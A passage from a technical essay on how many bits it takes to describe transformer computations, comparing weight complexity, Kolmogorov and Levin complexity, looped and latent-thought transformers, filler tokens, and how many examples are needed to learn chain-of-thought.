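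Leaving position encodings out of the count could hide a lot, including the circuit that Li and colleagues store in their position table. Counting the bits needed to specify the encoding is safer. Li and Wang use a simple formula to produce the whole encoding from the number s, which takes about 20 bits to specify for a window of a million tokens and 30 bits for a billion. The model grows only by the few bits needed to state how much memory it has.

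## Program length and running time as separate costs

The number of bits needed to describe Li and Wang's transformer grows slightly with the length of its context window, but doesn't depend on how long it runs. We need an exact definition of weight complexity to compare such counts between networks.

Take a fixed architecture and a code C that turns strings of bits, known as codewords, into settings of the network's weights. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. The weight complexity of a computation f under C is then

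W(f) = the length of the shortest codeword z such that the weights C(z) make the model compute f

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Many settings of the weights usually compute the same function, and the definition is based only on the one with the shortest codeword.

The weight complexity of f depends on the code C. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, and computes f when 20 of them have certain nonzero values and the rest are zero. A code that lists every weight takes 8,000 bits. A code that lists only the nonzero weights needs a 10-bit address and an 8-bit value for each, plus 10 bits to state how many there are, for a total of 370 bits. A code could also use the single digit 0 for exactly this setting and start all other codewords with a 1, which would make the weight complexity of f one bit.

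No code can do this for many computations at once, because a codeword of k bits uses up a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the available strings, and these fractions can add up to at most 1. Every code therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over settings of the weights, with one bit less for each doubling of the probability. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that every distribution also corresponds to a code, so any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity under some code. A low weight complexity is therefore informative only if the code's designer did not have that computation in mind.

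### Running for longer adds no new functions

Let F be a set of next-token generators, such as all the settings of one network's weights. Let F_T be the set of functions from prompts to final answers that these generators compute by writing T tokens. The central inequality in Joshi and colleagues' theory is

|F_T| ≤ |F|

where the bars mean the number of members. The proof takes two lines. For a given generator and a given T, the prompt determines every token, so each generator in F yields exactly one function in F_T. Every function in F_T arises in this way, so F_T cannot have more members than F.

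So log₂|F| bits are enough to specify a generator in F, and therefore everything it will write in response to any prompt, over any number of steps. For a network with N weights of b bits each, log₂|F| is at most bN. If each of T steps had its own generator, as in Malach's model, there could be |F|ᵀ combinations, and specifying one could take T times as many bits.

F_T can also be smaller than F, because two generators may differ only on strings that never occur. The inequality still holds if the model samples its tokens, but each generator then yields a probability distribution over answers instead of a single answer.

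The number of weights can be a poor guide to log₂|F|. A linear rule that reads the last d bits has d weights and a constant term. These can be real numbers with infinitely many digits, but most of the digits never affect the output. Joshi and colleagues show that such rules can compute at most (2e × 2ᵈ)^(d+1) different functions, where e is about 2.718. For d = 100, about 10,300 bits are therefore enough to specify any one of them.

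### Short programs with long runs

One way to define a class of computations is by running time, but the equivalent circuits generally take more bits to describe as running time grows. Joshi and colleagues prefer to limit program length. Their class PROG(S) contains everything a program of at most S bits can compute. There are fewer than 2^(S+1) such programs, so S + 1 bits identify any one of them.

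Some of these programs never halt, and others would take longer than the age of the universe, so both kinds are useless for answering questions. Joshi and colleagues therefore define PROG(S, T), which contains only the functions that such programs compute within T steps. The time limit can only exclude programs, so S + 1 bits are still enough for any T.

The next task is to find a set of next-token generators that can run everything in PROG(S, T) but whose size depends only on S. Linear rules don't seem suitable, because they need a separate weight for every distance they look back. The generators must look back any distance yet take few bits to specify.

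Joshi and colleagues' solution, a "universal base class", has one generator for every Turing machine table with S states. Each generator computes the current state and the symbol under the head from the tokens written so far, much as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does, and then looks them up in its own table.

Earlier researchers started with the transformer and proved that it could simulate a Turing machine. Joshi and colleagues started from the requirement that short programs should have short descriptions. This led them to something like a transformer, because attention is a natural way to look up the last symbol written on a cell.

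Programs for ordinary computers fit this scheme too. Joshi and colleagues note that a program of length S can be converted into a Turing machine with about S states, ignoring logarithmic factors, with only a polynomial increase in running time.

### A 100-state machine in 2,800 bits

These Turing machines read one of three symbols (0, 1 or blank), write a 0 or a 1, and then move left, move right or stay put. With 100 states, the transition table has 300 entries, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each entry specifies one of 100 next states, one of two symbols and one of three moves, so it has 600 possible values and takes log₂ 600 ≈ 9.23 bits. The whole table takes 300 × 9.23 ≈ 2,769 bits, or about 350 bytes.

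The table is the same whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. Joshi and colleagues' machines have no halting state and stop after T steps, so a full description must also include T, which takes only 10 bits for a thousand steps and 30 for a billion. By contrast, a position table for the equivalent circuit would take roughly 300,000 bits for a thousand steps and 2 trillion for a billion, ignoring constant factors.

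A table with S states takes 3S × log₂(6S) bits. This is about 38,000 bits for 1,000 states and 476,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes, for 10,000 states.

The 2,769 bits distinguish one 100-state machine from another. A complete description of the network must also include the shared procedure that reconstructs the tape, which takes the same number of bits for every table and every running time.

The count is also only an upper bound on the bits a computation needs. Renumbering the states other than the starting one doesn't change what the machine computes. There are 99! ≈ 2⁵¹⁸ ways to do this, so about 518 of the 2,769 bits usually encode only an arbitrary numbering. If the table has regularities, a short program may be able to generate it, and a different algorithm might compute the same function with far fewer states. A shorter description would lower the bound, but Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable,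 so no general method can confirm that a given description is the shortest.

There is a limit in the other direction. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for any computable code, the weight complexity of f can be smaller than its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) by at most a constant:

K(f) ≤ W(f) + c

This is because a program can contain the code's decoder and a simulator of the transformer, followed by the codeword for the weights. The constant c is the length of the decoder and simulator. The decoder for the code that gives f a one-bit codeword has to contain the 20 nonzero weights, so their bits count toward c instead of W(f).

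### What an additive constant can hide

Constants like c appear in nearly every theorem about description length, and they matter most when we compare two descriptions. Suppose two universal machines can imitate each other with translators of at most 500 bits. If procedure A is 50 bits shorter than procedure B on one machine, then on the other it could be anywhere from 1,050 bits shorter to 950 bits longer, because each length can shift by up to 500 bits in either direction. Ebtekar and colleagues note that even universal codes can favour sequences of a given length arbitrarily. The choice of machine may therefore entirely determine which of two short procedures is simpler.

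Statements about how description length grows depend much less on the choice of universal machine. If a computation's description stays the same length on one machine as the running time goes from a thousand steps to a billion, its length on another machine can vary only within constants that do not depend on the running time. No choice of universal machine can therefore make the description grow in proportion to the running time.

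Ebtekar and colleagues suggest measuring a program's length relative to the information already available. To produce *Hamlet*, a computer without a copy needs the whole text, perhaps compressed. A computer with internet access needs only a short command to download the play, and a person who knows it by heart needs only the title. The formal measure is conditional complexity, K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.

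For a trained network, the corresponding quantity is the number of bits a new procedure adds to weights that already encode a great deal. Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits for a goal counts only these added bits, since the label just has to pick out a concept the model already has.

### Charging for time by its logarithm

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time completely. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, argue that a theory of efficient learning therefore needs something else. One option is to put a limit on running time and count only programs that finish within it. Another is the measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, usually written Kt:

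Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time), over all programs that print x

Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total. If a 2,800-bit program runs for a thousand steps, the total is 2,810 bits, and if it runs for a billion steps, the total is 2,830. Making a program ten bits longer but about a thousand times faster leaves the total about the same.

The logarithm in Kt comes from the time it takes to search for programs. For a program of l bits that runs for t steps, the base-2 logarithm of Levin search's running time is about l + 1 + log₂ t, which is one more than l + log₂ t, the quantity Kt minimizes. Adding one bit to the program doubles the search time, and so does doubling the program's running time.

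Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) explains that a program can always contain x and print it, so Kt(x) is never much more than the length of x plus the logarithm of that length. Any program that does better must be shorter than this bound and finish within a known time, so only finitely many programs need testing. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes how program length and the logarithm of running time can be combined in other proportions, giving a range of measures. Counting each doubling of running time as one bit is therefore a convention, although the link with search makes it a natural one.

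These measures can differ greatly for a long computation such as repeated squaring. Suppose x is the result of squaring 5 a billion times modulo a known 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A program to compute x might be 200 bits long. If each squaring takes a million machine steps, the run takes 10¹⁵ steps. This adds 50 bits, so Kt is at most about 250 bits, far less than the 2,048 bits needed to store the answer.

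If programs may run for only 10¹² steps, enough for a million squarings, the 200-bit program is too slow. A program that contains one of the secret primes can finish in time by taking the shortcut, but the prime adds about 1,000 bits. A strict time limit can therefore make the shortest program that works much longer. A single forward pass imposes a similar limit. A chain of thought relaxes it, so the transformer can use a short program that takes many steps.

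### A code for transformers that matches program length

Shaw and colleagues asked whether some code for the weights of a transformer could be as good as Kolmogorov complexity. They studied two-part codes, which describe a set of weights and then use the resulting model to describe the correct answers in a dataset. The better the model predicts the answers, the fewer bits they take. The best total that any such code can guarantee, up to a constant, is the smallest value of

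K(f) + (bits needed to encode the answers using f)

over all computable models f. Shaw and colleagues proved that there are codes for transformer encoders that approach this total, up to an additive constant, as the number of layers and the size of the input window grow.

The transformer in the proof stores a program as data. It receives a row of extra tokens, called prompt tokens, before the input. Unlike a user's prompt, these tokens have embedding vectors that belong to the network's learned weights. One entry in each vector is +1 or −1 and represents one bit of the program. The remaining weights form an interpreter that simulates a universal Turing machine reading this program.

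Unlike the chain-of-thought constructions, the simulation writes out no intermediate steps. Each input position represents a tape cell, and its vector stores the cell's current symbol and whether the machine's head is there. In each layer that simulates the machine, one attention head fetches the symbol under the machine's head, and others read the neighboring positions to the left and right so that the machine's head can move. The feed-forward part looks up the machine's rule. Each of these layers carries out one step of the machine, and two more layers at the end convert the output into scores for the possible answers.

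All the layers have the same weights. Their size depends on the universal machine and on the number of possible inputs and outputs, but not on the program, the number of steps or the amount of tape. Only the prompt has to grow, because its tokens hold the program and provide blank cells for the machine to work on.

The code assigns the codeword z to the weight setting that consists of this interpreter and a program z, and it assigns no codeword to any other setting. The weight complexity of f is then exactly the length of the shortest program that computes f within the available steps and tape. As these limits increase, the weight complexity never rises, and it eventually reaches K(f) up to the constant.

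On its own, this is not very surprising. The designer chose the code to match the interpreter, and nobody would train a network under a rule that excludes nearly all settings of its weights. Shaw and colleagues' second theorem is more informative because it gives the same guarantee for a code defined without reference to Turing machines.

This code describes each weight by a probability distribution instead of an exact value. Groups of weights share a set of common values, each represented by a bell curve, and a weight close to one of these values takes few bits. In the prompt tokens, the common values are +1 and −1, so each bit of the program takes exactly one bit to encode. With a single wide bell curve centred on zero, it would take considerably more. If the program is shorter than the row of prompt tokens, the leftover entries can be random and take no bits.

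Shaw and colleagues tested this code on a 42-layer transformer whose hand-set weights compute the parity of up to 40 bits. The weights take only about 870 bits to encode, but training from random weights never produced a comparably short solution.

They also worked out what happens when a code lacks some of these features. In the table, l is the length of the program, s is the number of prompt tokens available, and t is the maximum number of machine steps, which roughly equals the number of layers.

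| How the code describes the weights | Bits needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Uses a few common values, includes only the prompt tokens that the program needs, and describes repeated layers once | l + log₂ s |
| The same, but without common values | Proportional to l, plus log₂ s |
| Also includes every available prompt token | Proportional to s |
| Also describes every layer separately | Proportional to s, plus an amount proportional to t |

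With 100,000 prompt tokens, a 2,800-bit program takes 2,817 bits under the best of these codes. Only the code in the last row needs many more bits when the program runs longer, because it describes the same layer repeatedly.

The number of parameters also depends on where the program is stored. If it is stored in the feed-forward weights rather than in the prompt tokens, Shaw and colleagues' construction needs a number of parameters proportional to l², or several million for a 2,800-bit program. Most of these parameters follow a regular pattern, but standard matrix compression methods would not find it.

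These guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited resources, and a real transformer might do the same job more compactly. Simulating a Turing machine makes poor use of a network that can do arithmetic and process many positions at once. Shaw and colleagues therefore treat the simulation as a worst case, which shows only that the best description need not be much longer than the program.

They did not extend the proof to decoders that write out intermediate steps. But they point out that such a decoder would not need identical layers to keep its description short, because it already uses the same weights for every token.

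### Depth without written steps

Shaw and colleagues' encoder produces its answer without writing intermediate steps, yet its description can be almost as short as the program it runs. A long computation can therefore have a short description even without written steps.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary deep network if some of its layers are copies of one another. Suppose twelve successive blocks of layers each contain the same 2,800-bit procedure. A code that lists the blocks separately takes 33,600 bits, while a code with a shorthand for repetition takes 2,800 bits plus about 4 bits for the number twelve. With such a shorthand, a chain of thought barely shortens the description of any computation that fits within the layers. Its advantage is that it can run the same procedure a million times instead of twelve.

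However, the copies still occupy twelve times as many parameters. If we care about how many parameters stay free for other uses, the relevant figure is 33,600 bits, and writing out the steps reduces it by more than 90%.

Another way to compare the two cases is by the size of their weights, which is closer to what training rewards. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step and so favours networks with a small norm, such as a small sum of squared weights. Each copy of a procedure in a separate layer adds to this sum.

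*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the norm to circuit size for networks with separate layers. Its theorem concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to the existing vector, as in a transformer. The norm is a weighted sum of parameter sizes. For functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates, keeping this sum small is roughly equivalent to finding a small circuit, although the circuit may have as many gates as the square of the minimum. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when the running time is much greater than the program's length. A circuit needs separate gates for steps that a program can carry out by repeating the same instructions.

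Repeating the same layers changes the result. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied a transformer that applies one block of layers over and over, with a constant number of bits per weight. As K(f) grows, the smallest norm that lets the network compute f approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

if we raise the norm to the appropriate power and measure weights in units of the smallest nonzero value. Running time does not appear in the formula. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries information mainly through its location in the matrix. Its value can convey only a constant number of bits, but choosing its location among many possible ones conveys about log₂ K(f) bits.

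For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. The construction in Musat's proof needs about 376,000, because the two figures converge very slowly. The theorem also describes only the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. Musat expects the same relationship in most other networks that reuse constant-precision weights and can run any program. That would include transformers with a chain of thought, but the proof does not cover them.

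## Reusing weights without writing text

Musat's transformer reuses one block of layers without writing anything between uses, so the saving in bits may come from reusing weights rather than from writing text. Looped transformers, latent thought and filler tokens make it possible to separate the two, because they all let a model compute more without new weights or readable intermediate results.

### Running the same layers again

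A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, give the basic form as

h₀ = P(x),  hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ),  y = G(h_R)

P turns the input x into vectors, F is a block of layers that runs R times, and G turns the final vectors into an answer. If F has four layers and runs 25 times, the vectors go through 100 layers in sequence, but the model stores weights for only those four layers, plus the weights of P and G.

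An ordinary transformer that composes 4,096 permutations of five objects in twelve rounds has to store twelve copies of the procedure for combining neighbours. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single layer is enough if it runs log₂ n times for n permutations. For 4,096 permutations, the paper's formulas give vectors with 60 entries and a feed-forward part with 14,442 intermediate entries, nearly all of them for the 120 × 120 possible pairs of permutations. For a million permutations, the layer runs 20 times and the vectors have 84 entries, but the feed-forward part stays the same size.

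Even this slight growth is unnecessary if the numbers inside the network can have about log n bits. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can recognise any regular language by running eight layers log₂ n times and then nine layers once, with the same weights for every input length. A looped transformer with fixed weights can also execute instructions contained in its input, as in a 2023 construction by Giannou and colleagues that Le and colleagues describe.

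Looping does not help equally with everything. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models that all ran 24 layers in sequence, with different numbers of distinct layers, and compared them with a four-layer model. These are some of their average scores:

| Model | Distinct layers | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 24 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
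| 12 layers, run twice | 12 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 4 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 4 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The simple reasoning tasks include following assignments such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b to find d. Four layers run six times did better on these tasks than 24 separate layers. Recalling facts depended much more on the number of distinct weights, as expected if each fact needs its own storage.

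Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of four layers. The blocks became nearly identical, and the model improved to 36.4 on maths problems without getting worse at predicting text.

### Exchanging tokens for loops

Saunshi and colleagues convert any transformer that writes m tokens, always choosing the most probable one, into a looped transformer that gives the same answer after m loops. They add m blank positions after the input. In each loop, the positions already filled stay unchanged, and attention passes the newest result one position to the right. Feed-forward layers then choose a token and look up its vector.

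The repeated block needs only a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, and the length of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the text's length. But Le and colleagues point out that the construction also uses m extra blank positions and longer vectors, so the loops alone don't produce the result. The blank positions in effect hold the same chain of thought without the model printing it.

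In October 2026, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* showed how to combine the two methods. It uses Li and Wang's queues, but runs the block L times for each written token, and each run performs one step of the queue machine. In the paper's small example, a queue holds seven symbols and L is 3. The model writes the machine's state at steps 6, 9, 12 and so on, while steps 7 and 8 happen only inside the network. At every step, the symbol the model needs was stored two tokens earlier by the same iteration of the loop, so a window of three tokens is enough for a queue of seven symbols.

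For a tape of a million cells and two levels of queues, the costs are as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| | L = 1 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per Turing machine step | 1,000 | 1 |
| Context window, in tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of the block per Turing machine step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entries held in the model's memory | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Learned weights | Fixed number | Same number |

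Only the visible quantities shrink, since the model does as much serial work as before and stores as much between steps. Because the theorem limits L to about 1,000 in this example, the loops can handle only the overhead of the queues, and the model must still write about one token for each step of the Turing machine.

The construction assumes that the input is in the model's memory, arranged by loop iteration, before the run begins. There is no proof that reading a prompt would put it there, and the bounds leave out the resources this would take. With softmax attention, the proof needs 32-bit arithmetic that rounds e⁻²⁵⁶ to exactly zero. The proof does not cover training, which may be difficult for large L because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the steps between tokens.

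### Feeding back vectors

In latent thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. The best-known version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The same weights produce every vector, just as they produce every token in an ordinary chain. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536.

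*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares CoT with Coconut and looped transformers. It represents a computation as a network of operations, some of which need the results of others. CoT carries out one operation at a time, so the number of tokens is proportional to the number of operations. Coconut and looped transformers can carry out all the operations at the same depth together, so the number of iterations is proportional to the depth of the network of operations. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes about 1,023 tokens with CoT and about ten loops with a looped transformer.

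This speed requires more weights. In Xu and Sato's construction, the looped model's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of operations, because its vectors have to hold many results at once. Their parameter count for CoT depends only on how hard a single operation is. But that count cannot include the wiring of an arbitrary circuit, which takes about T log T bits for T gates wherever the model stores it.

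Let TCᵏ be the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. Xu and Sato proved that, with logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial length, looped transformers and Coconut solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ when they run for about (log n)ᵏ iterations. A chain of thought with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This is because the chain consists of about (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ runs of log n tokens, and Li and colleagues had shown that a constant-depth circuit can replace each run.

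Loops are therefore strictly more powerful than chain of thought for the same number of steps if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, which is widely believed but unproved. For k = 1, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) gives graph connectivity as an example.

Xu and Sato also trained small models. When composing 64 elements of a group, such as permutations, the looped model was right 0.8 per cent of the time with four loops and always right with six, which is log₂ 64. CoT was right 0.8 per cent of the time with 16 steps and always right with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4 per cent accuracy with four loops, while CoT reached 82.5 per cent with 64 steps. Counting steps overstates the looped model's advantage in total work, because each loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while each new token needs a calculation at only one. Xu and Sato argue that each step still takes a similar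 time on parallel hardware.

CoT has its own advantage if the model samples its tokens at random, because it can then run randomised algorithms. For example, it can estimate how many settings of the variables satisfy a formula such as "(a AND b) OR (c AND NOT d)". In Xu and Sato's setting, latent thought has no randomness between the tokens of its answer. They proved that, if some counting problems can be approximated efficiently only by randomised algorithms, CoT can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot.

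This assumption is doubtful because many complexity theorists expect efficient randomised algorithms to have efficient deterministic replacements, and the usual form of that conjecture would cover these approximations. In practice, a developer could also give the looped model random numbers as input.

### Tokens with no content

Filler tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, are extra tokens with no content, such as a row of dots after the question. The model doesn't have to compute one before it can process the next, so it processes them all in the same forward pass. A million filler tokens give a 50-layer model more positions to work at in parallel, but it still does only 50 layers of serial work.

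Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers, averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. Earlier work had shown that they cannot solve problems outside this class, but whether they could solve every problem in it was an open question.

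The proof uses logical formulas about positions in the text. Suppose a model has to check whether a text of 100 symbols has the same symbol at two different positions, i and j. Each of the 10,000 pairs of positions gets its own filler token. At each filler token, the model computes which pair the token represents, looks up the two symbols and compares them. A later layer averages the results over all the tokens with the same i to determine whether any j matches, and another layer averages over i to determine whether any pair matches.

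A formula with three variables would take a million filler tokens. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on the length of the text. If the formulas can also include majority votes over pairs of positions, they can express every problem in uniform TC0.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses filler tokens to simulate circuits. Each token represents a gate or a wire, and two layers of the transformer compute one layer of the circuit. The paper considers transformers with constant precision, vectors of logarithmic length, and weights that can differ for each input length. These transformers can solve only some of the problems in AC0 without filler tokens, but can solve all of them with polynomially many. As in Li and colleagues' construction, the position encodings contain the circuit's wiring,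 so an irregular circuit must still be stored. The paper also reports that two-layer transformers could learn parity with filler tokens but apparently not without them.

These results depend mostly on the network's depth and its precision, which determines whether the class is AC0 or TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax and averaging hard attention give the same classes, and that wider vectors don't help once each position has about log n bits in total.

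Filler tokens and loops can also work together, with the tokens adding width and the loops adding depth. With logarithmic precision, the same weights can then solve much harder problems:

| What the model may use | Stages in sequence | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Fixed | Exactly TC0 |
| The same, plus about (log n)ᵈ loops | About (log n)ᵈ | Exactly TCᵈ |
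| Polynomially many written tokens | Polynomial | Exactly P |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result in the second row for every d ≥ 1. The added problems include evaluating logical formulas, multiplying long lists of matrices and recognising context-free languages, the nested patterns found in program code. Together, the classes TCᵈ make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Long chains of thought can therefore solve more than these padded and looped models, unless NC and P are the same.

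### What writing adds

A model with a million filler tokens uses its weights a million extra times but does no more serial steps. In a long serial computation, each use of the weights has to start from the result of the previous one. Loops, latent thought and written tokens all make this possible. Because the same weights then act repeatedly in sequence, program length and running time can vary separately. Writing tokens is the way available to an ordinary language model, whose layers each have their own weights.

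Joshi and colleagues' inequality also holds for loops, for the same reason it holds for written tokens. Describing a looped transformer therefore takes only the bits for its weights and about log₂ R bits for the number of loops, R.

Written tokens also serve as memory that grows during the run, because each token adds a position until the context window is full. A looped model has a fixed number of positions. With 10,000 positions and 65,536 bits at each, it can carry about 655 million bits from one loop to the next, no matter how many loops it runs.

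This memory is also durable. In an ordinary chain of thought, nothing overwrites a token, so the model can look it up thousands of steps later. A loop, by contrast, keeps adding to the same vectors, so leftovers from one iteration can interfere with the next. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal had to include steps that reset used entries to zero.

Finally, tokens are discrete, which removes small errors. If the correct token leads by a clear margin, a small error in the scores doesn't change the choice, and the next pass starts from exactly the right symbol. A vector that goes straight back into the network keeps its error. An error that grows by 1 per cent per loop becomes about 21,000 times as large after a thousand loops. A looped model can prevent this by rounding its vectors in every loop, as Brösamle and Eckstein's feed-forward layers do within a single pass.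 Rounding needs some extra weights, but the loop reuses them, so a longer run doesn't need more.

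## Whether training finds the short program

An expressivity theorem shows that suitable weights exist. Training can produce them only if the data contain enough information to single them out and some procedure can find them in a reasonable time. The data can contain more than enough information even when no procedure can find the weights in a reasonable time.

The table of a 100-state Turing machine takes about 2,769 bits, so there are about 2²⁷⁶⁹ possible tables. Suppose someone secretly picks one, runs it for a fixed number of steps on random prompts, and publishes only the prompts and the final answers. A table that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of prompts has at most a 0.99ᵐ chance of matching m published answers. With 192,000 answers, the chance that any table this inaccurate matches them all is far below 1 per cent, so a table that fits the data is almost certainly right on at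 least 99 per cent of new prompts. The running time makes no difference, because it doesn't change the number of tables. But the obvious way to find a table that fits is to try them all, and the number of tables has 834 digits.

Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set F of next-token generators, a number of answers proportional to log|F| is enough, however long the chains are. The same argument covers a much larger network if the learner always chooses, among the weights that fit the data, those with the shortest codeword. At most 2ᵂ settings of the weights have codewords of W bits or fewer, so the number of examples needed depends on the weight complexity of the target, not on the number of weights in the network. The learner would still need a way to find the shortest codeword.

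### Examples with and without the chain

Counting generators doesn't work if their weights are real numbers, because there are then infinitely many generators. For functions that output 0 or 1, learning theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. The VC dimension of a set of functions is the largest d for which there are d inputs on which the functions produce all 2ᵈ combinations of 0s and 1s.

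For example, the rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, although there are infinitely many of them. On the input 5, some of these rules output 0 and others output 1. But for any two numbers, such as 5 and 8, no rule outputs 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. Linear rules with d weights and a constant term have a VC dimension of d + 1.

To learn a single-step function, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension. Joshi and colleagues proved that a learner who sees only the answers from a generator that writes T tokens may need up to T times as many examples, and that some sets of generators do require that many. In their worst case, with a VC dimension of 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, a learner with fewer than 5,000 answers has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting a quarter or more of new prompts wrong.

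The learner needs the extra examples because the data don't include the chain that led to each answer. With two possible tokens, about 2ᵀ chains could follow a prompt, and the generator's output at any point in any of them might matter. If the data include the chain, only the T points along it matter.

Joshi and colleagues' bound for visible chains still grew with the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed this growth for every set of two-token generators with a finite VC dimension d, but their bound is also multiplied by the dual VC dimension. This can be as large as 2^(d+1), or 2,048 for d = 10, although for linear rules it is about the same size as d.

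Hanneke and colleagues also showed that when the data contain only answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and proportional to T, such as log T or √T, depending on the set of generators.

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then removed the extra factor. Up to a constant factor, learning to reproduce a whole chain without a mistake takes no more examples than the worst-case bound for learning to predict one token. However, the method that achieves this is impractically slow, because for every new prompt it builds a graph of all the chains that any generator in the set could produce on the training prompts and the new one.

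The voting method that Altabaa and colleagues later proposed matches this bound for two-token vocabularies. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives 18 voting generators for chains of a thousand tokens and 38 for chains of a billion. Without voting, a single generator that fits all the training chains can need a number of examples that grows with log T.

When a real network is trained on answers alone, the number of examples it needs must eventually stop growing with chain length, because a network with a finite number of bits is one of finitely many generators. For a linear rule with d weights, Joshi and colleagues' bound is proportional to dT when the chain length T is small, but never exceeds about d². With 100 weights, it stops growing once the chains are about 100 tokens long. Hiding the chain therefore increases the data needed by only a limited amount, at least for generators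 that take few bits to specify.

### Finding the weights

If the published data include the chains, finding the secret 100-state table is easy. Each token is the result of one step, and the earlier text shows which state and symbol led to it, so each token reveals one of the table's 300 entries. The learner only has to copy them.

Linear rules are nearly as easy. The weighted sum of the previous d tokens, plus the constant term, must be at least zero if the next token is 1 and negative if it is 0. A thousand chains of a thousand tokens give a million such inequalities, and linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that satisfy them all.

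When the data contain only the answers, most of the tokens in these sums are unknown, and each depends on the same unknown weights. Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every linear rule from such data, or even be sure of beating random guessing by a fixed margin. They assumed that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn from examples. A linear rule can simulate such a circuit by writing out its steps, so a fast way to learn the rules would also be a fast way to learn the circuits.

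The assumption is unproved, but it follows from the security of standard cryptography. With RSA, for instance, anyone can use the public key to produce any number of encrypted messages paired with their contents. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that, after some easy preprocessing, a constant-depth threshold circuit can decrypt these messages. An algorithm that could learn such circuits from examples would therefore learn to decrypt other people's messages.

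This is a worst-case result, so many particular rules may still be easy to learn from answers, though the result doesn't identify them. It does show that the difficulty is in searching for the rule, because a learner with unlimited time can learn the same rules from a moderate number of answers, and a learner that sees the chains can learn them in polynomial time.

### Early experiments with small transformers

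In 2024, Li and colleagues tested how much visible steps help transformers much smaller than those in use today. They trained the models from random weights on four tasks: adding numbers modulo a fixed number, composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a circuit. Researchers believe all of these tasks except modular addition are serial, but the squaring task used primes below 1,000, so it did not meet the exact conditions under which cryptographers assume repeated squaring is hard.

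They compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned only to give the answer. In the second, it also had to predict the result so far at each position in the input, but it could not read these predictions back. In the third, it learned to write the results as a chain and use them as input.

Hints give the model the same information about intermediate results as a chain does, but no extra serial steps, so they separate two possible benefits of a chain. Hints always helped compared with training on answers alone, and shallow models with hints could do modular addition at moderate lengths. On the three serial tasks, however, the full chain was always better than hints, by a wide margin when the model had few layers. On permutations, only the models with a chain did well. Without one, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing a number from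 1 to 5.

These models had an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and the researchers supplied the chains of thought. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model for each input length, so the experiments don't show whether any model learned a procedure that works at every length.

### A short solution that training misses

Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds the shortest description of the weights. They trained their parity transformer to minimise the total bits needed to encode its weights and the correct answers. Because they had already built a good solution by hand, they could tell whether a failure came from the objective or from the search.

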